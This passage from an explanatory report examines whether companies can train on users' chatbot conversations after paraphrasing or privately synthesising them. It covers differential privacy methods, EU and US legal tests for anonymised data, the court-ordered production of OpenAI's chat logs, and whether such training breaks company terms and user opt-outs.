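Summaries can also be provably private. Anthropic's Clio relies on a model to leave out private details, but Annamalai and colleagues point out that one conversation can change such a summary arbitrarily. *Urania* (2025) instead groups the conversations with a differentially private method, counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. A model then writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of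 LLM* (2026), a study of what people ask image generators for, uses this method and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones without a privacy guarantee.

### Replacing real instructions

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to the requests people send to chatbots, which contractors often read before a model trains on them. The researchers found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about 12,000 real requests from a public dataset, although its publishers had tried to remove conversations with identifying information.

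Researchers privately fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 180,000 requests that real people had sent to chatbots in 2023. They chose LLaMA partly because its original training data predated the requests. They used the model to write a million synthetic requests, sorted these into 1,000 clusters by meaning, and counted each real request as a vote for the nearest cluster. Clusters received 180 votes on average, and the researchers added noise of about 10 votes to each count, enough to help hide any one person's vote without changing the overall pattern much. They then picked synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy vote count. The private training used an ε of 5.94, and the voting raised the total only to 5.98.

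GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the requests, and the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 800 real requests with those of a baseline model trained on public exercises.

| Requests used for training | Wins against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Real, with no privacy protection | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, with voting, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, with voting, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
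| Synthetic, without voting, ε = 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real, with private training, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |

Using the private synthetic requests instead of the real ones lowered performance by only about one percentage point. Training privately on the real requests did worse, perhaps because it also had to protect the answers, which are much longer. It would also have let contractors see the real requests.

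But in this experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and the users' data only determined which kinds of question the model practiced on, so the small loss doesn't show that a private generator can pass on expertise contained in users' messages. By design, it can't pass on expertise that only one user had. An ε of 5.98 is weak protection by the table above. The guarantee allows a test to identify as many as 40% of the requests used while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others.

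Ponomareva and colleagues consider it an open question whether results from models with up to 13 billion parameters hold for much larger ones. Most private text in these studies is also no more than a few hundred tokens long, so it poorly represents a long working session with a chatbot.

### Keyboards and emails

Google and Apple both use differential privacy in products that handle private text. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of a model on its own text and sends back only the changes to the model. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has a differential privacy guarantee, but they give no ε. Ponomareva and colleagues cite earlier work on the keyboard as evidence that small models can remain useful with an ε below 10, and sometimes below 1.

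Phones can train only small models, so Google uses synthetic text for larger ones. Some of this text contains no user data, so it needs no privacy guarantee. To make it, Google had a public model turn web articles into the kind of conversation people type on a phone. Pretraining a small model on that text instead of ordinary web pages made its next-word predictions 22.8% more accurate in relative terms.

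Google has used users' typing to help weight synthetic training examples written by a large model. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the model produce pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. They gave more weight to the pairs that seemed closest to what people type, based partly on scores from a small model privately trained on users' phones. The company tested the results in its live product. Google has also used private synthetic text to train a safety classifier that runs on devices, according to Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*.

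Apple uses a method like Private Evolution for emails. It generates many synthetic messages, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?", and sends numerical representations of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which messages devices choose most often, but not what any one device chose. It can then write variations, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process. The emails never leave the device, and only people who have opted in to sharing analytics take part. *PrE-Text* (2024) had proposed a similar scheme, in which users' devices vote on synthetic samples.

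Apple doesn't publish an ε in its account of the method, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the noise gives. For a related feature that makes custom emoji, Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it, which suggests substantial noise. But these deployments improve typing and email features, and none trains a general chatbot on users' conversations.

### One message or one person

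How much privacy a given ε provides depends on the unit it protects. Yu and colleagues protected each request, so their ε of 5.98 applies to someone who sent only one. For someone who sent k requests, a per-request guarantee of ε weakens to as much as kε, and δ grows too.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Enron emails to show how uneven this protection can be. Half the senders wrote two emails or fewer, the average was 13.2, and one sender wrote 5,049. With an ε of 1 per email, someone with two emails has an ε of up to 2, and someone with 13 has an ε of up to 13. The sender of 5,049 emails gets no meaningful protection. Dana would be in a similar position if she spent months refining her valve in dozens of chats. More precise accounting can reduce the total ε for private training, but heavy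 users still get less protection than light users.

A company can protect each person equally by limiting how many messages it takes from anyone and adding more noise. It can also group the training data by user, average each user's gradients and cap the result, which limits the combined influence of that person's messages. Either approach reduces quality. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on up to ten emails per sender and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity rose from 19.5 with no privacy to 28.5 with an ε of 8 per sender, and to 35.2 with an ε of 1. On book summaries, with privacy applied per book, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3. The loss of quality therefore depends heavily on the data, and Yu and colleagues' one-point loss is weak evidence of how much quality a model would lose if each user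 were protected.

A privacy guarantee for each account can be weaker for a person who has several. Ponomareva and colleagues note that someone with two accounts might get an ε of 2 instead of 1. The same applies to a secret that several people share. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their joint drafts into Codex, so if each used their own account, the ε for their idea would double. Reusing the same chats also weakens the guarantee. If a company made a new synthetic dataset from them every month, each with an ε of 1, the total could reach 12 in a year.

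### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy lets a model learn what many users have in common, since that makes the data useful. But a fact that many people know can still be confidential. If hundreds of employees paste the same unreleased product plan into a chatbot, the plan could show up in the synthetic text without breaking the guarantee. *How are viral trends different* claims that Urania's summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do, but that claim is too strong when hundreds of conversations contain the same secret. What a model learns about a group can also let others draw conclusions about its members. Suppose it learned from many chats that people with Dana's illness usually stop working within a few years. An employer who knew her diagnosis could use that against her, even if she had never used the chatbot.

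Both methods also have to process the original messages, since private training runs on the users' own words and Private Evolution compares every message with the candidates. Apple does this comparison on the device, so the company doesn't receive the emails. A chatbot company already has the chats on its servers, so its users would have to trust it to restrict access to the originals and to any generator trained on them. With Yu and colleagues' method, contractors don't read users' requests, but a model is still trained on them. A company that has promised not to use someone's data would break that promise by processing the originals, however small ε is.

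The formula for ε doesn't account for permission, so a company could compute the same ε for people who agreed, people who refused and people who were never asked. When ε is small, the output would be almost the same without any one person's data, but not without the data of a million people who opt out together. A company might argue that one person's refusal is therefore pointless, but using that person's messages would still break a promise to leave them out of training. Strong differential privacy also makes such a broken promise harder to detect. If Dana had opted out and the company used her message anyway with an ε of 1, she couldn't establish this with any confidence by testing the synthetic text.

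## Is paraphrased data still personal data in law?

Privacy laws in Europe and the United States apply mostly to information about identifiable people. If a company can turn its users' chats into text outside that category, it can keep the text indefinitely and train on it without most of the duties those laws impose. In the EU, a faithful paraphrase of Dana's message would still be personal data, at least while the company has the original. In the United States, the answer depends on which rule applies, and one of them might exempt the paraphrase.

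### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Regulators decide whether a person is identifiable by considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national regulators coordinate, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explain the test in detail. Under the draft, an assessor asks whether the information relates to a person and whether someone could identify that person. Dana's paraphrase relates to her because it describes her job and her illness. A reader can identify her without learning her name if they can tell her apart from everyone else in a way that makes it possible to treat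 her differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. Similarly, the paraphrase singles out Dana because she is very probably the only pediatric nurse in her country with stiff person syndrome.

A way to identify Dana that exists only in theory wouldn't make the paraphrase personal data. The law disregards a method if the real likelihood of identification is insignificant, for instance because the attempt would be impossible, illegal or far too much work. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A legal ban counts only where it restrains people in practice, and a promise in a contract isn't a legal ban. The EDPB also warns companies against arguing that nobody would want to identify the person, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. It expects AI agents to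 keep reducing the time and cost involved, and Li's cheap matches between interviews and publications support that expectation. If identification becomes easy enough later, text that was once anonymous becomes personal data again.

### A paraphrase kept beside the original

The GDPR distinguishes anonymous data from pseudonymized data. A company pseudonymizes data by replacing the identifiers and storing whatever would reverse the change, such as a list matching codes to names, separately and securely. The result is still personal data for the company, because the company can reverse the change.

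A company that stores paraphrases beside the original chats may have no such list, but it could instead search the chats for the message closest in meaning to the paraphrase. Dana is probably the only person who has described a pump door that pinches a silicone flap shut, so the search would find her message, which contains her name and email address.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided a case about whether pseudonymized data is personal even for someone who doesn't have the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017, to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key matching codes to names.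 Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found against the SRB, and a lower court annulled that finding. The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The law firm Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes the main rulings. The comments the SRB collected related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Whether coded data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the organization holding it could identify the people. But the SRB's duty to tell people which organizations would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it should have named Deloitte even if Deloitte could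 identify nobody. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, an article on what the case means for AI training, describes the ruling as a departure from the earlier assumption that data is personal for everyone as long as anyone holds the key.

This helps a company that receives paraphrases more than the company that makes them. Suppose a chatbot company gives its paraphrases to a university, which studies them independently and never sees the originals. Regulators would ask whether the university could identify people from the data. If the company instead hires contractors to rate the paraphrases on its instructions, the EDPB would ask whether the company could identify people, so the contractors would be handling personal data even if they couldn't identify anyone themselves. The reviewers of ChatGPT prompts whom Cox described don't see usernames, but on this reading that doesn't exempt the prompts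 from the GDPR.

The company doing the paraphrasing still has the originals. The EDPB describes a media company that shares data with a public authority but keeps on its own servers the information needed to trace the people in it. The data may be anonymous for the authority, but the media company must still treat it as personal. If hackers could break into those servers, the data might be personal in the hackers' hands too.

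Forbidding staff to match paraphrases with chats probably wouldn't be enough by itself, since the EDPB accepts contractual limits only as a supplement to technical ones, and a company can change an internal rule more easily than a contract. Deleting the original chats would remove the easiest way to identify users, and might be enough for a chat about a soup recipe. But the paraphrase of Dana's chat would still describe her illness, her job and the size of her town, which together could still identify her.

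The EDPB accepts, though, that a company can produce anonymous data from chats while keeping the originals. A description of a topic that thousands of people asked about, like those Clio produces, may not point to any particular chat. But rewriting the chats is itself a use of personal data, so the GDPR applies to that step even if the result is anonymous.

### Three criteria for a rewritten dataset

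The EDPB's draft gives companies three criteria for testing a whole dataset. A company can treat the data as anonymous if it meets all three, and otherwise has to investigate further.

| Criterion | What the data must not allow | Dana's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | A combination of details that belongs to only one person | Fails, because of her job and illness |
| No Linkage | Matching a record with other information about the same person | Fails if she has posted about her illness, or once she publishes the valve |
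| No Inference | A conclusion about a particular person that could affect them and that depends on the data | Fails if a neighbor recognizes her and learns her diagnosis |

An assessor can apply the last criterion by removing one person's records from the original data, running the same process again, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, so text that a company generates with a small ε should meet this criterion easily, while a faithful paraphrase of Dana's message can't.

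The comparison also shows where the protection ends. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, then applies this to a new customer. The old records don't become personal data about the customer, because the bank's conclusion comes from a general pattern. Likewise, if an employer applied a pattern from synthetic text to Dana, it would be handling personal data about her, but the synthetic text could still be anonymous.

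The EDPB also considers a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If some people remain identifiable, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal unless it handles their data separately. Wen and Li's search settled on one person in only 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews, but a single reliable match would be enough to fail this test. The test is demanding for a company that paraphrases chats one at a time, because it would have to find the people like Dana among millions of ordinary paraphrases and have a good idea of what outsiders could look up about each of them.

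### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator requested, concludes that a trained model can contain personal data even though it stores only numbers, not a list of messages. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and it is still legally present if someone could extract it by reasonable means.

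A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone with direct access to it could extract data about anyone in the training set is insignificant. The likelihood that a user could obtain that data by asking questions, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Inaccurate information about a person counts as personal data too. A model built to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, can't be anonymous.

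The EDPB lists evidence that regulators should examine, without making any item decisive:

- how the company chose its sources, whether it considered using pseudonymized or anonymous data, and what it filtered out;
- whether it trained in ways that limit memorization, such as with differential privacy;
- whether audits confirm that it built the model as planned;
- how the model held up against extraction, membership inference and other known attacks.

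Good results against known attacks are evidence only about those attacks. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees use. If the company can't document its claim, regulators can find that it has broken its duty to show compliance.

Paraphrasing could support such a claim because it fits the EDPB's request to reduce the personal data in training and would make the model less likely to recite users' sentences. But Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a regulator who tested only for recitation could reach the wrong conclusion, so asking the model questions in new words is the more relevant test.

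The likelihood of extracting a single masked paraphrase from a model trained on a very large dataset would probably be insignificant. But the standard applies to every person, so one user who discussed the same medical history in hundreds of chats could be enough to make the model personal data. If the model meets the standard, it is anonymous and the GDPR wouldn't apply to its later operation. In the EDPB's view, that holds even if the company broke the law when it trained the model.

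### A definition under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organization that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another organization could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers in a joint opinion to reject the new definition, which they thought went beyond what the Court of Justice had decided.

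The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymization. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The final text depends on negotiations among the Council, Parliament and Commission, and the current definition applies until they finish. The EDPB may also revise its guidelines on anonymization, which were open for public comment until October 30.

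The outcome matters less for paraphrased chats than one might expect from the argument. Even under the Commission's wording, a company that kept Dana's original message could identify her from its own files. The change would mainly help the company's partners and customers, who receive the paraphrases without the originals.

The UK kept the GDPR's definition when it left the EU. Under the March 2025 anonymization guidance from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, the answer also depends on who holds the data. The regulator recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", someone who has no special knowledge at the start but wants to identify a person in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent and may search the internet and public records or ask people questions, but doesn't hack computers or commit burglary. When the regulator first described this test, more than a decade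 ago, finding one nurse would have taken patience. An intruder today can give the paraphrase to an AI agent with web search, so it is harder for paraphrased data to pass the same test.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so several definitions of de-identified data coexist. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identifying data is legal, not technical, because companies do it to escape the rules on identifiable data.

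The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has the definition that looks strictest. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient records for them. HIPAA would cover facts about Dana's illness in a record that her hospital sent to an AI company, but normally not the same facts in a message she typed into a consumer chatbot.

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify patient data. Under safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of an expected recipient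 identifying the patient is very small, and documents the reasons. The rule sets no number for "very small".

Safe harbor works better for a table with labeled columns than for a story. Its list of identifiers includes neither jobs nor diagnoses. A hospital's lawyer could argue that Dana's masked or paraphrased record qualifies, since the name, the town and the month are gone. An opponent could argue that the combination of job, illness and size of town is a unique characteristic. The Department of Health and Human Services gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example of such a characteristic. But it has said that knowing about research on re-identification doesn't by itself amount to actual knowledge about a particular record, so a hospital that had read Li's paper could still use safe harbor. An expert who took web-searching agents seriously should refuse to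 approve either the masked or the paraphrased record.

HIPAA also differs from the GDPR on keeping the originals. A hospital may keep a code that links the de-identified record to the patient, if it doesn't derive the code from the patient's information or disclose how to reverse it. The hospital can therefore keep the original record and still treat the other version as de-identified.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, set out a more general test in a 2012 report. A company's data falls outside the report's recommendations if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and contractually forbids recipients from doing so. The first condition requires justified confidence that nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular consumer or device. The FTC added that a company holding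 both identifiable and de-identified data should store them separately. It therefore accepts that a company may still have the originals, and relies on separate storage and public commitments to prevent anyone from matching them to the de-identified data.

California's Consumer Privacy Act turned a similar test into law. Information is deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, commit publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. Dana's paraphrase fails the first requirement, so it isn't deidentified even if the business meets the others.

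California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This is close to the EDPB's position, but the amendment sets no explicit threshold for how likely the output has to be. A company could argue that a model which might produce Dana's diagnosis once in a billion attempts isn't "capable" of it, and a regulator might disagree. Training on paraphrases instead of originals doesn't settle the question, because the amendment concerns what the model can output, not the wording it learned from.

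### Dana's message under each test

The table applies these tests to the four versions of Dana's message. "Covered" means that privacy law still treats the text as information about an identifiable person. The HIPAA rows assume that a hospital supplied the same facts from a patient record. The entries are judgments because no court has ruled on text like this.

| Test | Masked | Paraphrased | Summary | Synthetic |
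|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, company that keeps the chats | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably outside |
| GDPR, independent recipient | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably outside | Outside |
| UK motivated intruder | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably outside | Outside |
| HIPAA safe harbor | Arguably outside | Arguably outside | Outside | Outside |
| HIPAA expert determination | Covered | Covered | Probably outside | Outside |
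| FTC and California | Covered | Covered | Outside if the company makes and keeps the commitments | Outside |

The masked and paraphrased versions get the same result under every test. Paraphrasing removes Dana's spelling habits but keeps the facts about her, and each definition depends mainly on those facts.

The summary is the hardest case to classify. A stranger could not tell whom it describes, but the company that kept the chats could search them for health workers who had asked about safety valves, and might find only one. This is why the first two rows differ, although the text is identical.

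The synthetic request is the safest because it keeps only a theme from Dana's chat. If the model had written about the paramedic with the same valve, the company could probably trace the text back to her chat through the design. An outsider could do the same after she published the design. Whether such text still relates to Dana would be a harder legal question, since most of its details about its author are false.

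A company could also delete everything about the writer and keep only a sentence saying that opening the pump door pinches a silicone flap shut before the line comes loose. That sentence doesn't identify anyone, so none of these privacy laws covers it when the person holding it can't connect it with Dana. It is also the part of the message that Dana had shown to nobody. Other law, such as trade secret law, might protect it.

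### Twenty million de-identified chats

OpenAI has made almost the same point in court. The New York Times and other news organizations, which are suing the company over copyright, wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduces their work. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later accepted 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The plaintiffs estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were relevant, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

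In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute, ordered OpenAI to de-identify all 20 million chat logs and produce them. She found that even chats that copied nothing could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. She accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought three safeguards protected them. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists them: the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order already restricted how the plaintiffs could use evidence in the case.

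OpenAI (2025) objected that the judge had misunderstood what de-identification does. The company's process removed names, contact details and numerical identifiers. OpenAI had told the court in two sworn declarations that the process was not designed to remove private information that identifies nobody. It argued that a chat about someone's finances, immigration status, trading strategy or journalistic investigation would stay private and sensitive after the name was removed. It added that the same court had shielded the Times's own chat logs, which contained the same kind of information.

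Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI had to produce the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A district judge can overturn an order like Wang's only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein didn't have to decide how private the chats were. Neither judge ruled on whether de-identified logs count as personal information under a privacy statute.

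The ruling is therefore weak support for a company that wants to treat de-identified chats as harmless. The judges relied on both de-identification and a court order that limits who may read the logs and why. No such order covers a model trained on paraphrased chats, and anyone who uses the model can get answers from it.

OpenAI's argument was sound, though it lost. The same argument applies to the "de-identified data" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions, which the company couldn't rule out having used to improve its models. By its own account to the court, such data can still contain a proprietary strategy.

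## Does paraphrasing keep a company within its terms and the user's choice?

A company has to keep its promises even if a paraphrase falls outside privacy law. Its contracts and opt-out settings mostly concern what it does with a user's words, so they can cover a paraphrase that identifies nobody.

Training on paraphrases would break the usual promise to business customers. It would probably also break the promise to a consumer who has opted out, at least for conversations that began after the opt-out. A consumer who left training on has usually agreed to terms broad enough to include paraphrasing. Users would have difficulty getting a remedy, because courts want evidence of harm and a reworded text seldom provides it.

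### Four common sentences

| Promise | Does training on a paraphrase break it? |
|---|---|
| "We do not train on your data" | Yes, as most people would understand it |
| "We do not use Customer Content to train" | Yes, because making the paraphrase uses the content |
| "We remove identifying information before training" | Only if the paraphrase still identifies someone |
| "New conversations will not be used once you opt out" | Yes for conversations that begin after the opt-out, no for earlier ones |

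Companies rarely define "your data" in marketing or on settings pages. The FTC judges claims about it by how a reasonable consumer would understand them. A company could argue that a paraphrase is its own text because its model wrote every word, but Dana would hardly think that a description of her valve stopped being hers once a model had reworded it.

Contracts with businesses do define their terms. In an older version of OpenAI's *Business terms*, "Customer Content" means the "Input" a customer provides and the "Output" the service returns. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's promise that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Paraphrasing that content for training would be such a use, because a model has to process the content to paraphrase it. This is true even though the paraphrase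 itself is arguably not Customer Content, since the customer neither typed nor received it. The same clause lets OpenAI use the content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and rewriting chats for training serves none of those purposes. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the same ban.

A promise not to train *on* customer content is weaker. Anthropic used that wording in its 2025 commercial terms, and a company bound only by those words could argue that it trained on paraphrases, not on the content itself. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would make the promise nearly worthless and courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them. A customer who wants certainty would still be safer with a clause that names paraphrases, summaries and other derived data. OpenAI's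 *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, have no such clause.

Whether a company keeps a promise to remove identifying information depends on what the company means by "identifying". The masked paraphrase of Dana's message keeps the promise if the word covers only names and contact details, but not if it covers anything that would let someone identify her, because the paraphrase still mentions her job and illness. Some companies promise less. For business customers who choose to share their data, OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says only that the company takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training datasets, which masking a few phone numbers would do.

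The opt-out promise also depends on the word "used". If Dana opts out on Monday and describes her valve on Tuesday, paraphrasing Tuesday's chat for training still uses that chat, which breaks the promise. But the promise covers only new conversations, so OpenAI could paraphrase last month's chat for training long after Dana opted out.

### Clauses that reserve derived data

Privacy policies often contain a clause that a company could read as permission to paraphrase everyone's chats, including those of people who opted out. In OpenAI's policy for most of the world, quoted in ConductAtlas' *De-identification and Aggregate Data Use* from a March 2026 copy, the company reserves the right to combine or mask personal data until it "no longer identifies you" and then use the result for purposes listed elsewhere in the policy, including improving its services. Similar wording appeared in OpenAI's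 *Privacy policy* (2023).

That reading has two weaknesses. The clause covers only data that "no longer identifies you", so it doesn't cover a paraphrase that singles Dana out. It also conflicts with the more specific promise on the opt-out page. A federal appeals court faced a similar conflict in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024). Google had told Chrome users that it wouldn't receive certain personal information unless they turned on synchronization, but its general privacy policy disclosed that it collected such data. The trial judge ruled for Google based on the general policy. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user who read all the disclosures would have thought they were consenting. A user who has read "new conversations will not be used to train our models" would have good reason to think they had not agreed to training on reworded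 versions.

Companies also reserve rights to usage data, which normally means records of how people use a product, such as features, times of access and device types. A paraphrase of a user's writing doesn't fit that description, but some companies have defined the category much more broadly. In 2023, Zoom's terms allowed it to train AI on "Service Generated Data", which included data Zoom generated in connection with customers' use of its video calls. A paraphrase written by Zoom's own model would arguably have qualified. After a public outcry that August, Zoom promised not to train its AI on customers' audio, video or chats without their consent. It later removed the exception for consent.

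American health law is clearer. The Department of Health and Human Services has said that de-identifying a patient record is a use of the record, so a company that handles records for a hospital can de-identify them only if its contract allows it. If Dana's hospital sent her record to an AI company under a contract to handle its records, the company couldn't paraphrase it for its own training without the hospital's permission, even if the paraphrase identified nobody.

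### Rewriting needs its own legal basis

Paraphrasing personal data also counts as processing under the GDPR, which defines processing to include "adaptation or alteration." The company therefore needs a lawful basis for it. The usual options are the user's consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on European users' chats. It must show that it has a legitimate aim, that it needs the data for that aim, and that users' interests and reasonable expectations don't outweigh its own. Paraphrasing can help with the last requirement, because regulators and courts take safeguards into account. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Among other safeguards, the court considered that Meta removed details such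 as names and contact information. But those users had chosen to make their posts public. Chatbot users expect more privacy, and those who have switched training off expect the company not to train on their chats at all.

If a company collected the chats for one purpose and later wants to use them for another, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Dana asked for help with a description and mentioned a serious illness. Training a general model has little to do with her request, though a thorough paraphrase would count as a safeguard. This test doesn't apply if the company told users about training from the start, because training was then one of the original purposes.

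European regulators accepted in 2014 that anonymizing data is normally compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it, provided that the process reliably produces anonymous data. A paraphrase that actually hides Dana's identity is therefore easier to justify legally than one that only appears to.

Her diagnosis is another obstacle. The GDPR bans processing health data unless one of several exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. For a chatbot company, the most likely exception would be explicit consent, which people don't give by leaving a setting unchanged. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. Removing the diagnosis by paraphrasing would help at the training stage, but the paraphraser would first have to process the message that mentions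 it.

Business customers are also protected because the AI company usually handles their data only on their instructions. If it paraphrased the data to train its own models, it would be acting for its own purposes and would become directly responsible for having a lawful basis. OpenAI promises in its *Data processing addendum* to hold its subcontractors to comparable obligations and to remain liable for what they do. Contractors who rated paraphrases for OpenAI's benefit would be doing work the customer had not hired OpenAI to do.

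Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that €9 million of that was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### If the user changes her mind

Suppose Dana agrees to let a company train on her chats, the company paraphrases one in March, and she withdraws her consent in April. Her withdrawal doesn't make the March paraphrasing unlawful. But from April, the company needs another legal basis for anything more it does with her personal data, including keeping the paraphrase or training on it. If it has none, it must erase both the paraphrase and the original.

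When a company relies on legitimate interests instead, the user can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the user's interests. This right covers data the company already holds, so it is broader than an opt-out limited to new conversations. Anthropic promised more than OpenAI when it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It told users that if they later switched training off, it would stop using their stored chats in future training runs, though those chats would remain part of any training already under way or finished. It didn't mention paraphrases in that promise. A user would expect a reworded copy to be excluded along with the chat, but a company that had already separated the copy from the account might not be able to find it.

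If the paraphrase is truly anonymous, the GDPR gives Dana no right to have it erased. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, as summarized by ConductAtlas, content may stay in training datasets if the company de-identified it and disconnected it from the account before the user asked for deletion. So what a user can have deleted depends partly on how quickly the company processes chats, which the user can't see.

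Companies that have cut the link may say they can't tell which records belong to whom. The GDPR lets them refuse some requests for this reason, including erasure, but only until the person supplies information that lets the company identify them. Dana could supply a copy of her original message, and the company could search for the paraphrase closest in meaning. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data except where the law requires it, and an erasure request could be such a case.

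Deleting a paraphrased chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. OpenAI told Canada's privacy commissioner that "untraining" a model after a deletion request is not currently feasible, according to the commissioner's investigation, quoted in the weblog post *Lawsuits Claim OpenAI and Perplexity Shared User Data for Advertising*. Winograd (2023) argued in *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets* that the permanence of the traces data leaves in a model undermines basic privacy rights.

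### What the FTC has warned about and ordered

The FTC is the main public check on such promises in the United States. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to honor their confidentiality commitments, whether made in contracts or in advertising. The warning covered companies that promise not to train on customer data and then do so "directly or through workarounds", and paraphrasing the data first looks like a workaround.

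A month later, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. Quietly adding a clause about derived data and applying it to old chats would fit that description. Anthropic was more open in 2025, when it showed users a notice and limited the new use to new or resumed chats, though the switch allowing it was on by default. Both FTC warnings were blog posts, so they aren't legally binding, but they apply principles from earlier cases.

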